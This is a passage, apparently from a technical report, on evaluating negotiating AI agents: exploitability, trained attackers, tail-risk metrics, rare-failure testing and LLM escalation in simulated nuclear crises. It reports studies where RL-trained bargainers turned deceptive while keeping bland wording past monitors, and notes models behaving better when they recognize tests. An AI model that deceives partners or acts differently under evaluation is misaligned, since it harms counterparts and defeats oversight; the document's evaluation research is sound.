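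Suppose A and B simultaneously demand shares of $100 and, as before, get nothing if their demands add up to more than $100. A demands $70 and B demands $60. A could have earned $40 by demanding $40, and B could have earned $30 by demanding $30. Their regrets are $40 and $30, so NashConv is $70.

Papers define exploitability differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides NashConv by the number of players, which gives $35 here. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does the same. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of one family of training methods, notes that researchers often use "exploitability" for NashConv itself in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) extends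 that usage to two-player games in general. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) divides NashConv by twice the range of payoffs, which would give 0.35.

In poker the choice matters little, because anything B could still gain would come from A, so B's regret equals A's possible loss. A poker agent that plays an equilibrium strategy is also guaranteed a minimum average result against any opponent. Bargaining offers no such guarantee. Demanding $50 is an equilibrium strategy with a partner that also demands $50, but it earns nothing with one that demands $70.

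### Zero regret and nothing gained

Here are four pairs of demands in the same game:

| A's demand | B's demand | A gets | B gets | NashConv | Destroyed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| $70 | $70 | $0 | $0 | $60 | $100 |
| $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

When both sides demand everything, each can reach a deal only by demanding nothing, which pays no better than an impasse. Neither has any regret, although together they have destroyed all the value. This pair does as well on NashConv as the pair that splits the money evenly, and better than the pair that gets $40 each.

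Language models have produced the same kind of result. *GTBench* (2024) found that CodeLlama-34b, a 2023 model, had less regret than GPT-4 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. CodeLlama testified against its partner far more often than GPT-4 did. In a single round, testifying earns more points than staying silent whatever the partner does, so a player that always testifies has no regret. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both stay silent and 1 if both testify, and a player who testifies alone gets 5. Two silent players then have a NashConv of 4 and a total of 6 points, while two players who testify have a NashConv of zero and a total of 2 points.

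NashConv therefore needs a measure of total value next to it. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plots the two as separate curves over training, including for Sheriff, a game in which the players' interests only partly conflict.

### Freezing the agent and training an attacker

Finding out what a hostile partner could do takes four steps:

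1. Play the agent with an ordinary baseline partner and record both sides' payoffs.
2. Freeze the agent, so that it stops learning.
3. Train a new partner against it, or search for one, with the partner's own payoff as the only reward.
4. Play the finished attacker against the agent in fresh negotiations and record both payoffs again.

What an exploitability test measures depends on the attacker's reward. An attacker rewarded for hurting the agent could refuse every deal, which would hold any agent to its disagreement payoff regardless of its skill. Such an attacker is useful only for checking whether it can talk the agent into a contract worse than no deal.

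Freezing the agent turns a two-player game into an ordinary learning problem, because the attacker faces a fixed environment. In small games, a computer can find the best attack exactly. *NashDreamer* (2026) does this by working backward through every possible course of the game, and *Modular Discovery* uses linear programming. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) released exact calculations for five large games and applied them to more than 7,000 training runs. In those runs, methods designed for adversarial games did no better than general-purpose ones.

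Most bargaining games are still too large for this. Li and Wellman estimate that each player in the ten-round item game could face on the order of 10¹¹ different situations, so they trained attackers with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a newer version of the procedure. It trains new attackers against each of the last 20 or 40 versions of the agents, adds them to a pool with the existing strategies, and estimates payoffs from 1,000 simulated games for each combination of strategies. Regret is the gain from switching to the best strategy in the pool, so an attacker trained against one version is also tried on the others.

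Recording both payoffs shows what kind of harm the attacker did:

agent's loss = attacker's gain + extra value destroyed

All three terms compare the attacker with the baseline partner. The Bargaining Table, the game of contested discs, provides real numbers, because the students whose recorded choices Aharon and colleagues reused were in effect frozen agents. With a student as the baseline partner, the results for students in the orange role were:

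| Program playing blue | Program's gain over a student | Orange student's loss | Extra value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.6 | 38.7 | 25.1 |
| Adaptive | 12.3 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

The greedy program destroyed almost two points for each point it gained. The adaptive program gained nearly as much, but almost all of its gain came directly from the student, and the total rose slightly. An evaluator who tracked only destroyed value would have missed the adaptive program's exploitation. Neither program was trained as an attacker, so one that was might have taken more.

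The attacker's language may not reveal the exploitation either. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made language models more deptive as bargainers. Their wording stayed bland, but their offers became so poor that the other side should have walked away. A monitor that looks for threats or insults would miss this, so evaluators have to compare every logged offer with the recipient's disagreement payoff.

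### Why a failed attack proves little

A learned attacker shows that at least one strategy gains a certain amount. The best possible attacker might gain more, so the result is only a lower bound on what a partner could gain. Timbers and colleagues tested how loose this bound can be on simple poker programs whose weaknesses they could calculate exactly. Their attacker, which combines learning with search, competed with an older method that uses hand-written poker knowledge:

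| Target program | Learned attacker found | Older method found |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each of the two methods missed about a third of a weakness that the other found almost completely. An evaluator should therefore run several kinds of attacker and report the strongest result. When many attackers are tried, one may look strong by luck, so the final measurement needs new negotiations that were not used to choose the attacker.

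An attacker can also fail to find an agent's weaknesses if it never succeeds during training. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against several saved versions of a chess program. It learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers think it never won a game against the later versions, and so never learned what winning required. The fully trained program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so good counter-strategies almost certainly existed. The same could happen in bargaining if an agent refuses nearly everything an untrained attacker proposes. Starting with an attacker that is already a competent negotiator should help.

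Measuring a player's exploitability requires an opponent built to exploit that player, because a strong general opponent can win much less from it. In a small poker game, a nearly perfect program won only 30% of what the best possible opponent would have won from a weak learned player. The program's strategy was designed to avoid losing to any opponent, and it did not look for this player's mistakes.

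An attack may also succeed for a reason that has little to do with how well the agent bargains. In the board game Go, Timbers and colleagues' attacker reliably beat a strong program by steering it into positions where it misjudged the final score. Human players would have removed the attacker's captured stones and awarded the game to the program, but the software's scoring rule counted them. An attacker in a negotiation could similarly win by exploiting the software that reads the final contract. That flaw is worth fixing, but one has to read the transcripts to tell whether a win came from it or from poor bargaining.

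Training an attacker takes a lot of computing. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's AI chips for a day. Many evaluators instead prompt a language model to play a difficult partner. Liu and colleagues tried sellers that begged, insulted the buyer or refused nearly every offer. With the insulting seller, an untrained Qwen3-30B buyer averaged a reward of −0.158, so it would have done better to walk away every time. A buyer trained with reinforcement learning performed better, and with one of the three sellers its bargaining score was more than eight times that of the best other model. Testing with prompted sellers first takes little computing, but they don't learn from their results, so a buyer that withstands them may have a weakness that none of them tried to exploit. Varying the opening offer also takes little computing, and it is worth testing because Cosentino and colleagues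 found that their agents' final agreements depended heavily on it.

In bargaining, the lower bound applies to the attacker's gain but not to the agent's loss. Suppose an agent normally earns $50 out of $100. An attacker takes $70, leaves the agent $10 and destroys $20. With more training, the attacker takes $75 and leaves the agent $25, so the agent's measured loss falls from $40 to $25 even though the attacker gains more. This can't happen in poker, because the attacker can gain only what the agent loses.

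Exploitability results also go out of date quickly. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models take more from weaker partners. An agent that was safe from last year's attackers therefore needs to be tested again against newer ones.

### Treating the choice of agent as a game

A trained attacker is an extreme case, and most partners will be ordinary agents that other firms chose because they do well. Li and Wellman's meta-game evaluation asks how an agent does with partners of that kind. It treats the choice of agent as a game in its own right, in which each firm picks a training method and earns whatever the resulting agent earns. The steps are:

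1. Train each method several times with different random seeds. Li and Wellman used ten.
2. Play every trained agent with every other and record both payoffs. They simulated 20,000 games per pairing.
3. For each method, draw ten of its seeds at random, allowing repeats, and average their results. This gives a table with one row and one column per method.
4. Find an equilibrium mixture, meaning a set of shares for the methods such that no method earns more against the mixture than those already in it.
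5. Calculate each method's regret, which is how much less it earns against the mixture than the best method does.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times (they did it a million times) and report how much the regret varies.

Resampling the seeds (bootstrapping) shows whether a method's rank depends on a few lucky training runs. Weighting partners by the equilibrium mixture keeps a method from ranking high by beating partners that nobody would deploy.

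Li and Wellman compared 17 methods on the item game, 14 of them learned. The other three were fixed rules. Tough never accepts an offer and always proposes the division that is best for itself. Soft accepts everything, and makes a random proposal if it has to go first. The third rule moves at random. The first two columns of numbers are for the version of the game in which waiting is free, and the last two are for the version with discounting and a risk of breakdown:

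| Method | Regret, free delay | Average payoff, free delay | Regret, costly delay | Average payoff, costly delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best learned method | 0.00 | 6.16 | 0.00 | 6.15 |
| Tough | 1.80 | 4.02 | 4.54 | 2.69 |
| Soft | 3.19 | 3.77 | 1.92 | 4.35 |
| Random | 4.27 | 2.39 | 4.16 | 2.37 |

Average payoff is the mean across all 17 methods as partners. Tough beats Soft when there is no penalty for delay, but a penalty reverses their order and gives Tough a higher regret than moving at random. FCP, a learned method whose agents agree readily, shows a similar effect. Its regret was 1.12 without the penalty, the highest of any learned method, but only 0.36 with it.

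Li and Wellman also report the product of each method's payoff and its partners' payoff, so we can estimate what the partners earned. With free delay, two agents from the equilibrium mixture earn about 6.6 points each. Tough earns about 4.8 and its partner about 1.4, so most of the harm Tough does is destroyed value. Soft earns about 3.4 and its partner about 7.8, so Soft gives up 3.2 points while its partner gains 1.2.

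These regrets measure how much a firm would gain by switching to another of the 17 methods, given the partners in the mixture. They don't measure how easily a partner could exploit a method, since an agent with no regret could still lose badly to an attacker trained to beat it.

The study also confirms that low regret in self-play does little to guarantee low regret against other opponents. Most methods reached an approximate equilibrium with their own training partners, but some learned methods had regrets of up to 1.1 points against the mixture.

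The choice of equilibrium can also decide the result. Take three agents in the $100 game. T always demands $70, U demands $50 and L demands $30. Each cell shows what the agent in that row earns:

| | Partner T | Partner U | Partner L |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | $0 | $0 | $70 |
| U | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| L | $30 | $30 | $30 |

If everyone uses U, nobody gains by switching. Against that population, T's regret is $50 and L's is $20. But a mixture of 40% T, 17% U and 43% L is also an equilibrium. All three agents earn $30 against it, so they all have zero regret, and 40% of the value is lost. When a game has several equilibria, Li and Wellman choose the one that spreads the shares most evenly, because it rewards agents that cope with many kinds of partner. In this example, their rule selects the mixture, which makes T look as good as U. An evaluator should check whether the ranking changes under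 another equilibrium and report how much value the chosen one captures.

### A rigid partner and language models

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) applied the same framework to nine variants of language models, along with reinforcement learners and fixed rules. Each language model was given a prompt describing the bargaining problem. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the lowest exploitability and the best combination of total value and fairness. The Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against Tough, a rigid partner. Some models accepted Tough's offers below their outside option in about half of turns.

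The rate at which an agent accepts bad offers per turn understates how exploitable it is, because one bad acceptance ends the negotiation. If an agent has a 50% chance of accepting each bad offer, a partner that makes the offer up to three times will succeed in seven out of eight negotiations.

Tough is a good test of exploitability, although it was a poor choice of agent in Li and Wellman's study. It needs no training, and an agent facing it can always protect itself by declining. Accepting less than the outside option is a mistake under any theory of fairness, so the result doesn't depend on a benchmark for dividing the surplus.

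GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025, so the ranking of companies may no longer hold. Smithline and colleagues also found that adding strategic guidance to the prompt in steps reduced blatant mistakes. Part of the weakness therefore came from the instructions, which a firm can change without waiting for a better model.

### The price of flexibility

An agent could avoid being exploited by never giving way, but two such agents can't agree unless they happen to want the same deal. Stastny and colleagues studied this tradeoff with their flexible tit-for-tat agents. When the partner seems to be following a different fairness standard, these agents pick a new one at random from a set of accepted standards.

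Suppose that both players in the concert game, where Bach pays (4, 1) and Stravinsky pays (2, 2), are flexible in this way and choose again after every mismatch until they match. Each player can favor the concert it prefers:

| A's chance of choosing Bach | B's chance of choosing Stravinsky | Average number of wasted rounds | Chance of settling on Bach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 90% |
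| 100% | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | They never match | – |

If B chooses evenly, A can get its own way every time without wasting any extra rounds, so this exploitation shifts value from B to A without destroying any. B can defend itself by favoring Stravinsky as strongly as A favors the other concert. That restores B's even chance of getting the concert it prefers, but the players then waste more than four times as many rounds.

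No design escapes the tradeoff completely, as a version of an argument in Stastny and colleagues' appendix shows. Suppose A normally goes to Bach, where B earns 1 point per round, but B goes to Stravinsky every time. B earns 2 points whenever A joins it there, so if A joins it in more than half of the rounds, B does better by insisting than by going along with Bach. A must therefore stay away at least half the time to give B no reason to insist, and neither player earns anything in those rounds. An agent that always gives in wastes almost no rounds, but the other player gains by insisting.

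How much flexibility is best depends on whether partners can learn. With a partner whose behavior is already fixed, A loses nothing by giving way, since 2 points per round is better than zero. But other firms may notice that A gives way. If B's firm would have accepted Bach from a stubborn agent, A loses half of its 4 points by having a reputation for giving way. A test with a trained attacker will show this loss, which a test with fixed partners will miss.

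### Is refusing an unfair offer a mistake?

The same issue arises when an agent turns down a low offer that still beats its outside option. Suppose a partner makes one offer out of $100, and the agent accepts anything at or above its minimum. A partner trained against the agent will discover the minimum and offer exactly that:

| Agent's minimum | Earns from a partner that always offers $30 | Regret with that partner | Earns from a trained partner |
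|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $30 | $0 | $1 |
| $30 | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| $50 | $0 | $30 | $50 |

Holding out for $50 is a mistake with the fixed partner, where it costs the agent $30 and destroys $100, but it is the best of the three policies with the partner that learns. Regret holds the partner's behavior fixed, so it always counts the refusal as an error and can't measure any deterrent effect.

The value of the deterrent depends on how often the agent will bargain again with partners who know its record. Refusing an offer of $30 costs the agent $30. If the refusal raises later offers to $50, the agent gains $20 in each later negotiation. That can't cover the loss if only one negotiation remains, but over ten it does on average if the refusal has more than a 15% chance of raising the offers. The refusal isn't justified if the partner will never return and nobody else will hear of it, or if $30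 was all the partner could afford.

People seem to refuse for reasons of this kind, or out of annoyance. Lewis and colleagues' most stubborn model lost many deals to such refusals, which made its stubbornness less profitable. A bargainer also loses much less by turning down one offer than by ending the talks, since the refusal may use up only a turn, as in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. An evaluator should therefore record what the partner offered after each refusal, and test the agent both with partners that adapt to it and with partners that don't.

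Deterrents also go wrong when agents misread each other. Stastny and colleagues had to change how their tit-for-tat agents detected betrayal, because noisy forecasts made them punish partners that had done nothing wrong. Even perfect detection may not help if the agents follow different fairness standards. In the concert game, A's harshest punishment is to keep going to Bach, and B's is to keep going to Stravinsky. If each treats the other's first choice as a betrayal and punishes it forever, both earn nothing from then on. An evaluator who saw only their choices could not tell whether they were punishing each other or insisting on the concert they preferred.

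## Finding rare catastrophic breakdowns behind a good average

Suppose a firm is choosing between two agents. Agent X earns 10 in almost every negotiation, but one in 1,000 turns into a conflict in which it loses 1,000. Agent Y earns 10 in 85% of its negotiations and reaches an impasse, worth zero, in the other 15%.

X averages 8.99 (0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000), compared with 8.5 for Y, and fails to reach a deal far less often. But a single conflict with X loses as much as 100 deals earn, while the worst outcome with Y is a missed deal.

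Many small gains can offset one huge loss in an average. Tail measures include only the worst outcomes. The worst 1% of X's negotiations average −91 and consist of the conflicts (0.1% of all negotiations) and some ordinary deals (the other 0.9%). The worst 1% of Y's negotiations are all impasses and average 0.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The two standard tail measures come from finance. The evaluator first chooses a share α, such as the worst 1% of outcomes:

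- value at risk = the payoff at the upper edge of the worst α
- conditional value at risk = the average payoff within the worst α

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses conditional value at risk because common measures of spread cut off the tails. One such measure, the interquartile range, is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It is zero for both X and Y because both percentiles are 10 for each agent.

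| Worst share (α) | Value at risk, X | Value at risk, Y | Conditional value at risk, X | Conditional value at risk, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | −91 | 0 |
| 5% | 10 | 0 | −10.2 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 4.95 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8.99 | 8.5 |

At the 1% level, value at risk ranks X above Y. It depends only on the payoff at the 1st percentile, so it would still be 10 for X if the payoff from a conflict were minus one million. Conditional value at risk does reflect the conflicts, but a program that calculates it by averaging every payoff at or below the value at risk will return 8.99 for X. That is X's overall average, because all of X's payoffs are at or below 10. Sorting the negotiations by payoff and averaging exactly the worst 1% avoids this error.

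The choice of α also matters. X overtakes Y once α exceeds about 10%, because ordinary deals then outweigh the conflicts. An evaluator can avoid relying on a single α by plotting the whole tail, as *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) does for language-model agents doing multi-step tasks.

A firm about to deploy an agent needs to know how bad that particular agent's worst outcomes are. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures this by applying conditional value at risk to repeated runs of an agent that has stopped learning. Pooling results from several training runs would mix the risk that one agent fails with the risk that training produces a bad agent.

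### Whose payoff, and over what period

Tail measures cannot detect a catastrophe if a fight and a missed deal have the same payoff, as they do in any benchmark that scores every failure as zero.

The evaluator also has to decide whose payoffs to use. Suppose conflict doesn't lower X's payoff but drops its partner's from 10 to −1,000. The worst 1% of X's payoffs would then average 9, and the partner's would average −91. A firm that checked only its own results would see no problem. A marketplace operator needs to check the tails of both parties' payoffs, and a regulator may also need to measure outsiders' losses.

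To measure the tail of the combined payoff, the evaluator should add both parties' payoffs in each negotiation, then sort the negotiations by that total. Adding the parties' separate tail averages can overstate the danger, because the two parties may have their worst results in different negotiations.

The period over which earnings are totalled also matters. Suppose the firm conducts 1,000 negotiations a year and conflicts occur independently. In the worst 1% of years, X earns about 5,500 and Y about 8,200. X earns 490 more in an average year, so a firm that could absorb an occasional bad year might reasonably choose X.

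That reasoning fails if a single conflict could bankrupt the firm or start a war, because X has a 63% chance of at least one conflict each year. It also fails if conflicts come in clusters. Copies of one model may all react badly to the same unusual event, so a thousand firms using them could all have conflicts on the same day.

### Why training on the average leaves the conflicts in place

Suppose X could prevent all its conflicts by walking away from 15% of its negotiations, which would turn it into Y. Its average would fall by 0.49, so training on expected return would reverse the change and bring the conflicts back. The training would be working correctly, but its objective allows occasional disasters if the average is higher.

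The learner also gets little information about conflict from its data. A batch of 500 negotiations has a 61% chance of containing no conflict. In such a batch, X seems to earn exactly 10, and its lead over Y looks three times as large as it is. When a conflict occurs, it lowers the batch's average by about two points, but the drop doesn't show which of the agent's choices caused the conflict.

Developers can train on conditional value at risk instead. *Return Capping* (2025) describes the usual method, which runs a batch of episodes, discards all but the worst fraction α, and adjusts the agent to do better in those. With a batch of 1,000 and α at 1%, the agent learns from ten negotiations. If it defuses a conflict and gets a good deal, that negotiation is among the 990 discarded, so it never learns from its success. This problem is known as "blindness to success" (*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization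 with Quantile Gradients*, 2026).

Several methods reduce the waste. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) samples risky conditions more often than they naturally occur, and uses this to train on tails as small as the worst 1%. The two newer methods change the calculation so the agent can learn from every episode. Still, none of these methods can teach an agent to avoid a conflict that never comes up in training.

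A tail measure is also a poor target by itself, because an agent that walked away from every negotiation would average 0 in its worst 1% of negotiations, the same as Y.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If each negotiation independently has a chance p of ending in conflict, then

chance of seeing no conflict in n negotiations = (1 − p)ⁿ

For X, 1,000 negotiations will miss the problem 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ of the time, or 37%. Here is what a test of that length can show:

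| Conflicts in the test | Chance | X's measured average | Average of X's worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10.00 | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 8.99 | −91 |
| 2 | 18% | 7.98 | −192 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 6.97 or less | −293 or less |

Tail estimates are noisy because they depend on a few conflicts, and the average depends on the same conflicts. Evaluators who prefer the average to avoid this noise can therefore still be misled. A test that includes no conflicts overstates the average by about one point, which is twice X's true lead over Y. Reducing the standard error of the tail average to about 10 would take 100,000 negotiations.

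Setting the same formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure rule out only rates above 1 in 333. At that rate X would average about 7, well below Y's average, so the test couldn't even establish which agent has the better average.

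Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, three times as many negotiations as Liang and Xu ran in their study. With one failure in 30,000 trials, we could rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,300. Liang and Xu's three flagship models reached a deal in all 720 of their negotiations in the main experiment, which is compatible with a pooled impasse rate of up to 0.4%.

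These bounds assume independent trials drawn from the situations the agent will face. Replaying 100 scenarios 300 times each also produces 30,000 trials, but if the agent fails in only 1% of possible scenarios, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of the scenarios where it fails.

### Finding the worst partners and situations

An average over partners can hide a pairing that fails badly. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested pairs of language models that shared a pool of resources. Each agent could send up to five messages, and then both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceeded what the pool held, both got nothing.

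This happened in 15.7% of rounds. The study covered six pairings of three models, each at three levels of conflict between the agents' goals. Across these 18 combinations, the failure rate ranged from 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini with compatible goals to 38.8% for two copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash with strongly conflicting goals.

At the highest level of conflict, two copies of Claude failed in 30.0% of rounds and two copies of GPT-5 mini in 22.7%, while Claude paired with GPT-5 mini failed in 10.6%. Pairs of different models therefore don't always fail most often, so a search for the worst pairing must include copies of the same model.

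Each combination had only 160 rounds, so an evaluator should retest the worst pairings before reporting them. A combination with no failures in 160 rounds could still have a true failure rate of nearly 2%.

Failure rates also vary by situation. Averaged over all pairings, the failure rate was 24.7% when goals conflicted strongly and 6.9% when they were compatible. When Yao and colleagues prevented copies of the same model from communicating, the copies' failure rate under strong conflict rose from 30.5% to 78.2%. Evaluators should therefore report separate results for large and small stakes, for negotiations with and without deadlines, and for working and broken communication.

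### Oversampling danger and correcting for it

It makes sense to test situations more heavily if an evaluator suspects they are dangerous. Suppose X's conflicts occur only when it faces a rigid partner under a deadline. Such negotiations make up 1% of real ones, and 10% of them end in conflict.

In 1,000 ordinary trials, the evaluator would expect one conflict. If half of the trials use the dangerous combination, the evaluator can expect 50. Dividing 50 by 1,000 would give a rate of 5%, fifty times too high, so each trial needs a weight:

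weight = how often the situation occurs in reality ÷ how often it occurs in the test

A dangerous trial has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02. The corrected rate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, which is 1 in 1,000. This method, called importance sampling, gives a standard error of about 13% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 55,000 trials to be as precise.

The estimate depends on the evaluator correctly identifying the dangerous situations. A trial from the supposedly safe group has a weight of 1.98, so a single conflict there would triple the estimated rate. An evaluator who skipped the safe group altogether would miss any conflicts there and underestimate the rate.

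In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) automated the search for dangerous situations. Their main example was a simulated humanoid robot trained to stand without falling. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than it took to train the robot.

Their solution used the robot's own training history. Earlier versions fell more often, so the researchers trained a second network on those falls to predict which starting positions were risky. They then drew many random starting positions, tested the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the robot fell. The results for the humanoid were:

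| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one fall (median of five agents) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first row shows only that a failure exists. Estimating the failure rate took hundreds of times more episodes, because the tests had to cover all the ways of falling. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing produced no falls in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those. Guided testing found a version at least three times as reliable.

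A negotiation evaluator could likewise save early versions of an agent and learn which opening demands, deadlines and partners led them into conflict. This method would fail if training had removed the early mistakes and introduced new ones. A firm that buys access to a finished language model also couldn't use it, because the firm would have no early versions to study.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimizing for a failure, as guided search does, can also turn up cases too rare to occur in practice and miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. A search for bargaining failures should therefore cover only partners that somebody might plausibly deploy, including trained attackers like those used to measure exploitability.

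Rare failures in language models remain difficult to find. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested ways to build a system that generates realistic transcripts containing a chosen rare behavior. No existing training method beat a simple baseline that samples from the model until it has real examples and then trains on them, so evaluators still have to find some failures by repeated sampling first.

### Escalation between language models

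In simulated crises, language models can escalate sharply against each other, and the danger depends on the situation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these actions from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions.

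GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. The median score of its highest-scoring action in each game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 (above a strategic nuclear threat) with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

Escalation also helped GPT-5.2 win. It won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. Training it to win would have reinforced the escalation that a safety evaluator should worry about.

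All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen actions worth 950 and 725, and the rule raised both to 1,000. An evaluator should log both the chosen action and the one that took effect. GPT-5.2 is still partly responsible for the outcomes, because accidents were far more dangerous after it had already escalated that far.

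No model made a concession in any game, even when it was losing, though eight of the available actions were concessions of some kind.

The games were few and deliberately artificial. All nine open-ended games ended without all-out war, but that result is compatible with a true rate of all-out war as high as 28%. The deadlines also came with different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the deadlines' effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

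Results are milder when models make single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a state in written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

Repetition may explain part of the contrast with Payne's results. A 2% chance per decision becomes a 33% chance over 20 independent decisions. A rate per answer therefore can't substitute for a rate per conflict, especially when an opponent's moves can make each decision more dangerous than the last.

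Jensen and colleagues also found large differences between situations and between identical runs. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real circumstances. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and 24% of prompts produced both nuclear and non-nuclear advice, so a single run per scenario would miss many of the extreme answers.

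### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can provide information sooner. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, two copies of a small model bargained over road space. The researchers looked for exchanges in which one agent pressed or dismissed the other, which responded by raising its demand. This happened in every negotiation that broke down but in only 2.7% of those that reached agreement.

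The comparison makes the pattern look like a better warning sign than it is, because negotiations that broke down always ran for the full five rounds, which gave the pattern more chances to appear. The study also provides little evidence about catastrophic conflict, since a breakdown led only to a split of the road in proportion to traffic.

Near misses can also help estimate the rate of disasters. Suppose 10% of test negotiations produce a threat. The evaluator creates variations on those situations, keeps the ones that still produce a threat, and finds that 10% of them lead to sanctions. Variations on the sanctions cases lead to open conflict 10% of the time. The estimated rate of open conflict is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, although the evaluator never had to find anything rarer than 1 in 10 at any stage.

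Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how often 12 models produce excessively long output, with as few as 200 evaluations. They haven't tested it on conflict. It needs a graded measure of severity, and it will work poorly if agents skip the intermediate steps. In one of Payne's games, for example, GPT-5.2 went from an action scored 80 to one scored 725 in a single turn.

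Jones and colleagues instead forecast rare behavior by measuring how close each test case came to producing it. They estimated the chance p that a given query would elicit a harmful answer, even if it usually didn't, and converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the score and the share of queries that exceed it follow roughly a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

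They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the highest risk in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the maximum among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, and it would be enough to flag an agent for closer testing. It wouldn't settle the choice between X and Y, because a tenfold error in X's conflict rate could put its average as low as −0.1 or as high as 9.9. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which won't hold if partners learn to provoke the agent.

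### Who decides how bad a conflict is?

The evaluator can measure how often X gets into a conflict, but the −1,000 is an assumption, so a critic could fairly object that the choice of that number determined the winner.

The ranking by average is more sensitive to the assumed loss per conflict than the ranking by tail. X has the higher average unless the loss exceeds 1,490, so that ranking would reverse if the true loss were 50% higher than assumed. Y has the better worst 1% whenever the loss exceeds 90, which would still be the case if the true loss were a tenth of the assumed figure. Reporting the conflict rate, the assumed loss and these break-even points lets readers substitute their own estimate of the loss.

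As with the penalty in the Bargaining Table, the substitution works only if the agents would behave the same way with different stakes. Payne's scores can't be used as losses because they are positions on a ladder and don't measure damage.

### When the model recognizes the test

Language models sometimes behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. This is a more serious problem than noise because running more trials doesn't fix it. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in deployment, and the evaluator can rule out conflict rates above 1 in 1,000 instead of above 1 in 10,000. If the model recognizes every test, the trials provide no evidence about deployment.

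A model that recognizes a nuclear crisis as a game could also look more dangerous than it is, because it may play to win when nobody gets hurt. The high rates of nuclear use that Payne found are therefore weak evidence, either way, of what the same models would do with real weapons.

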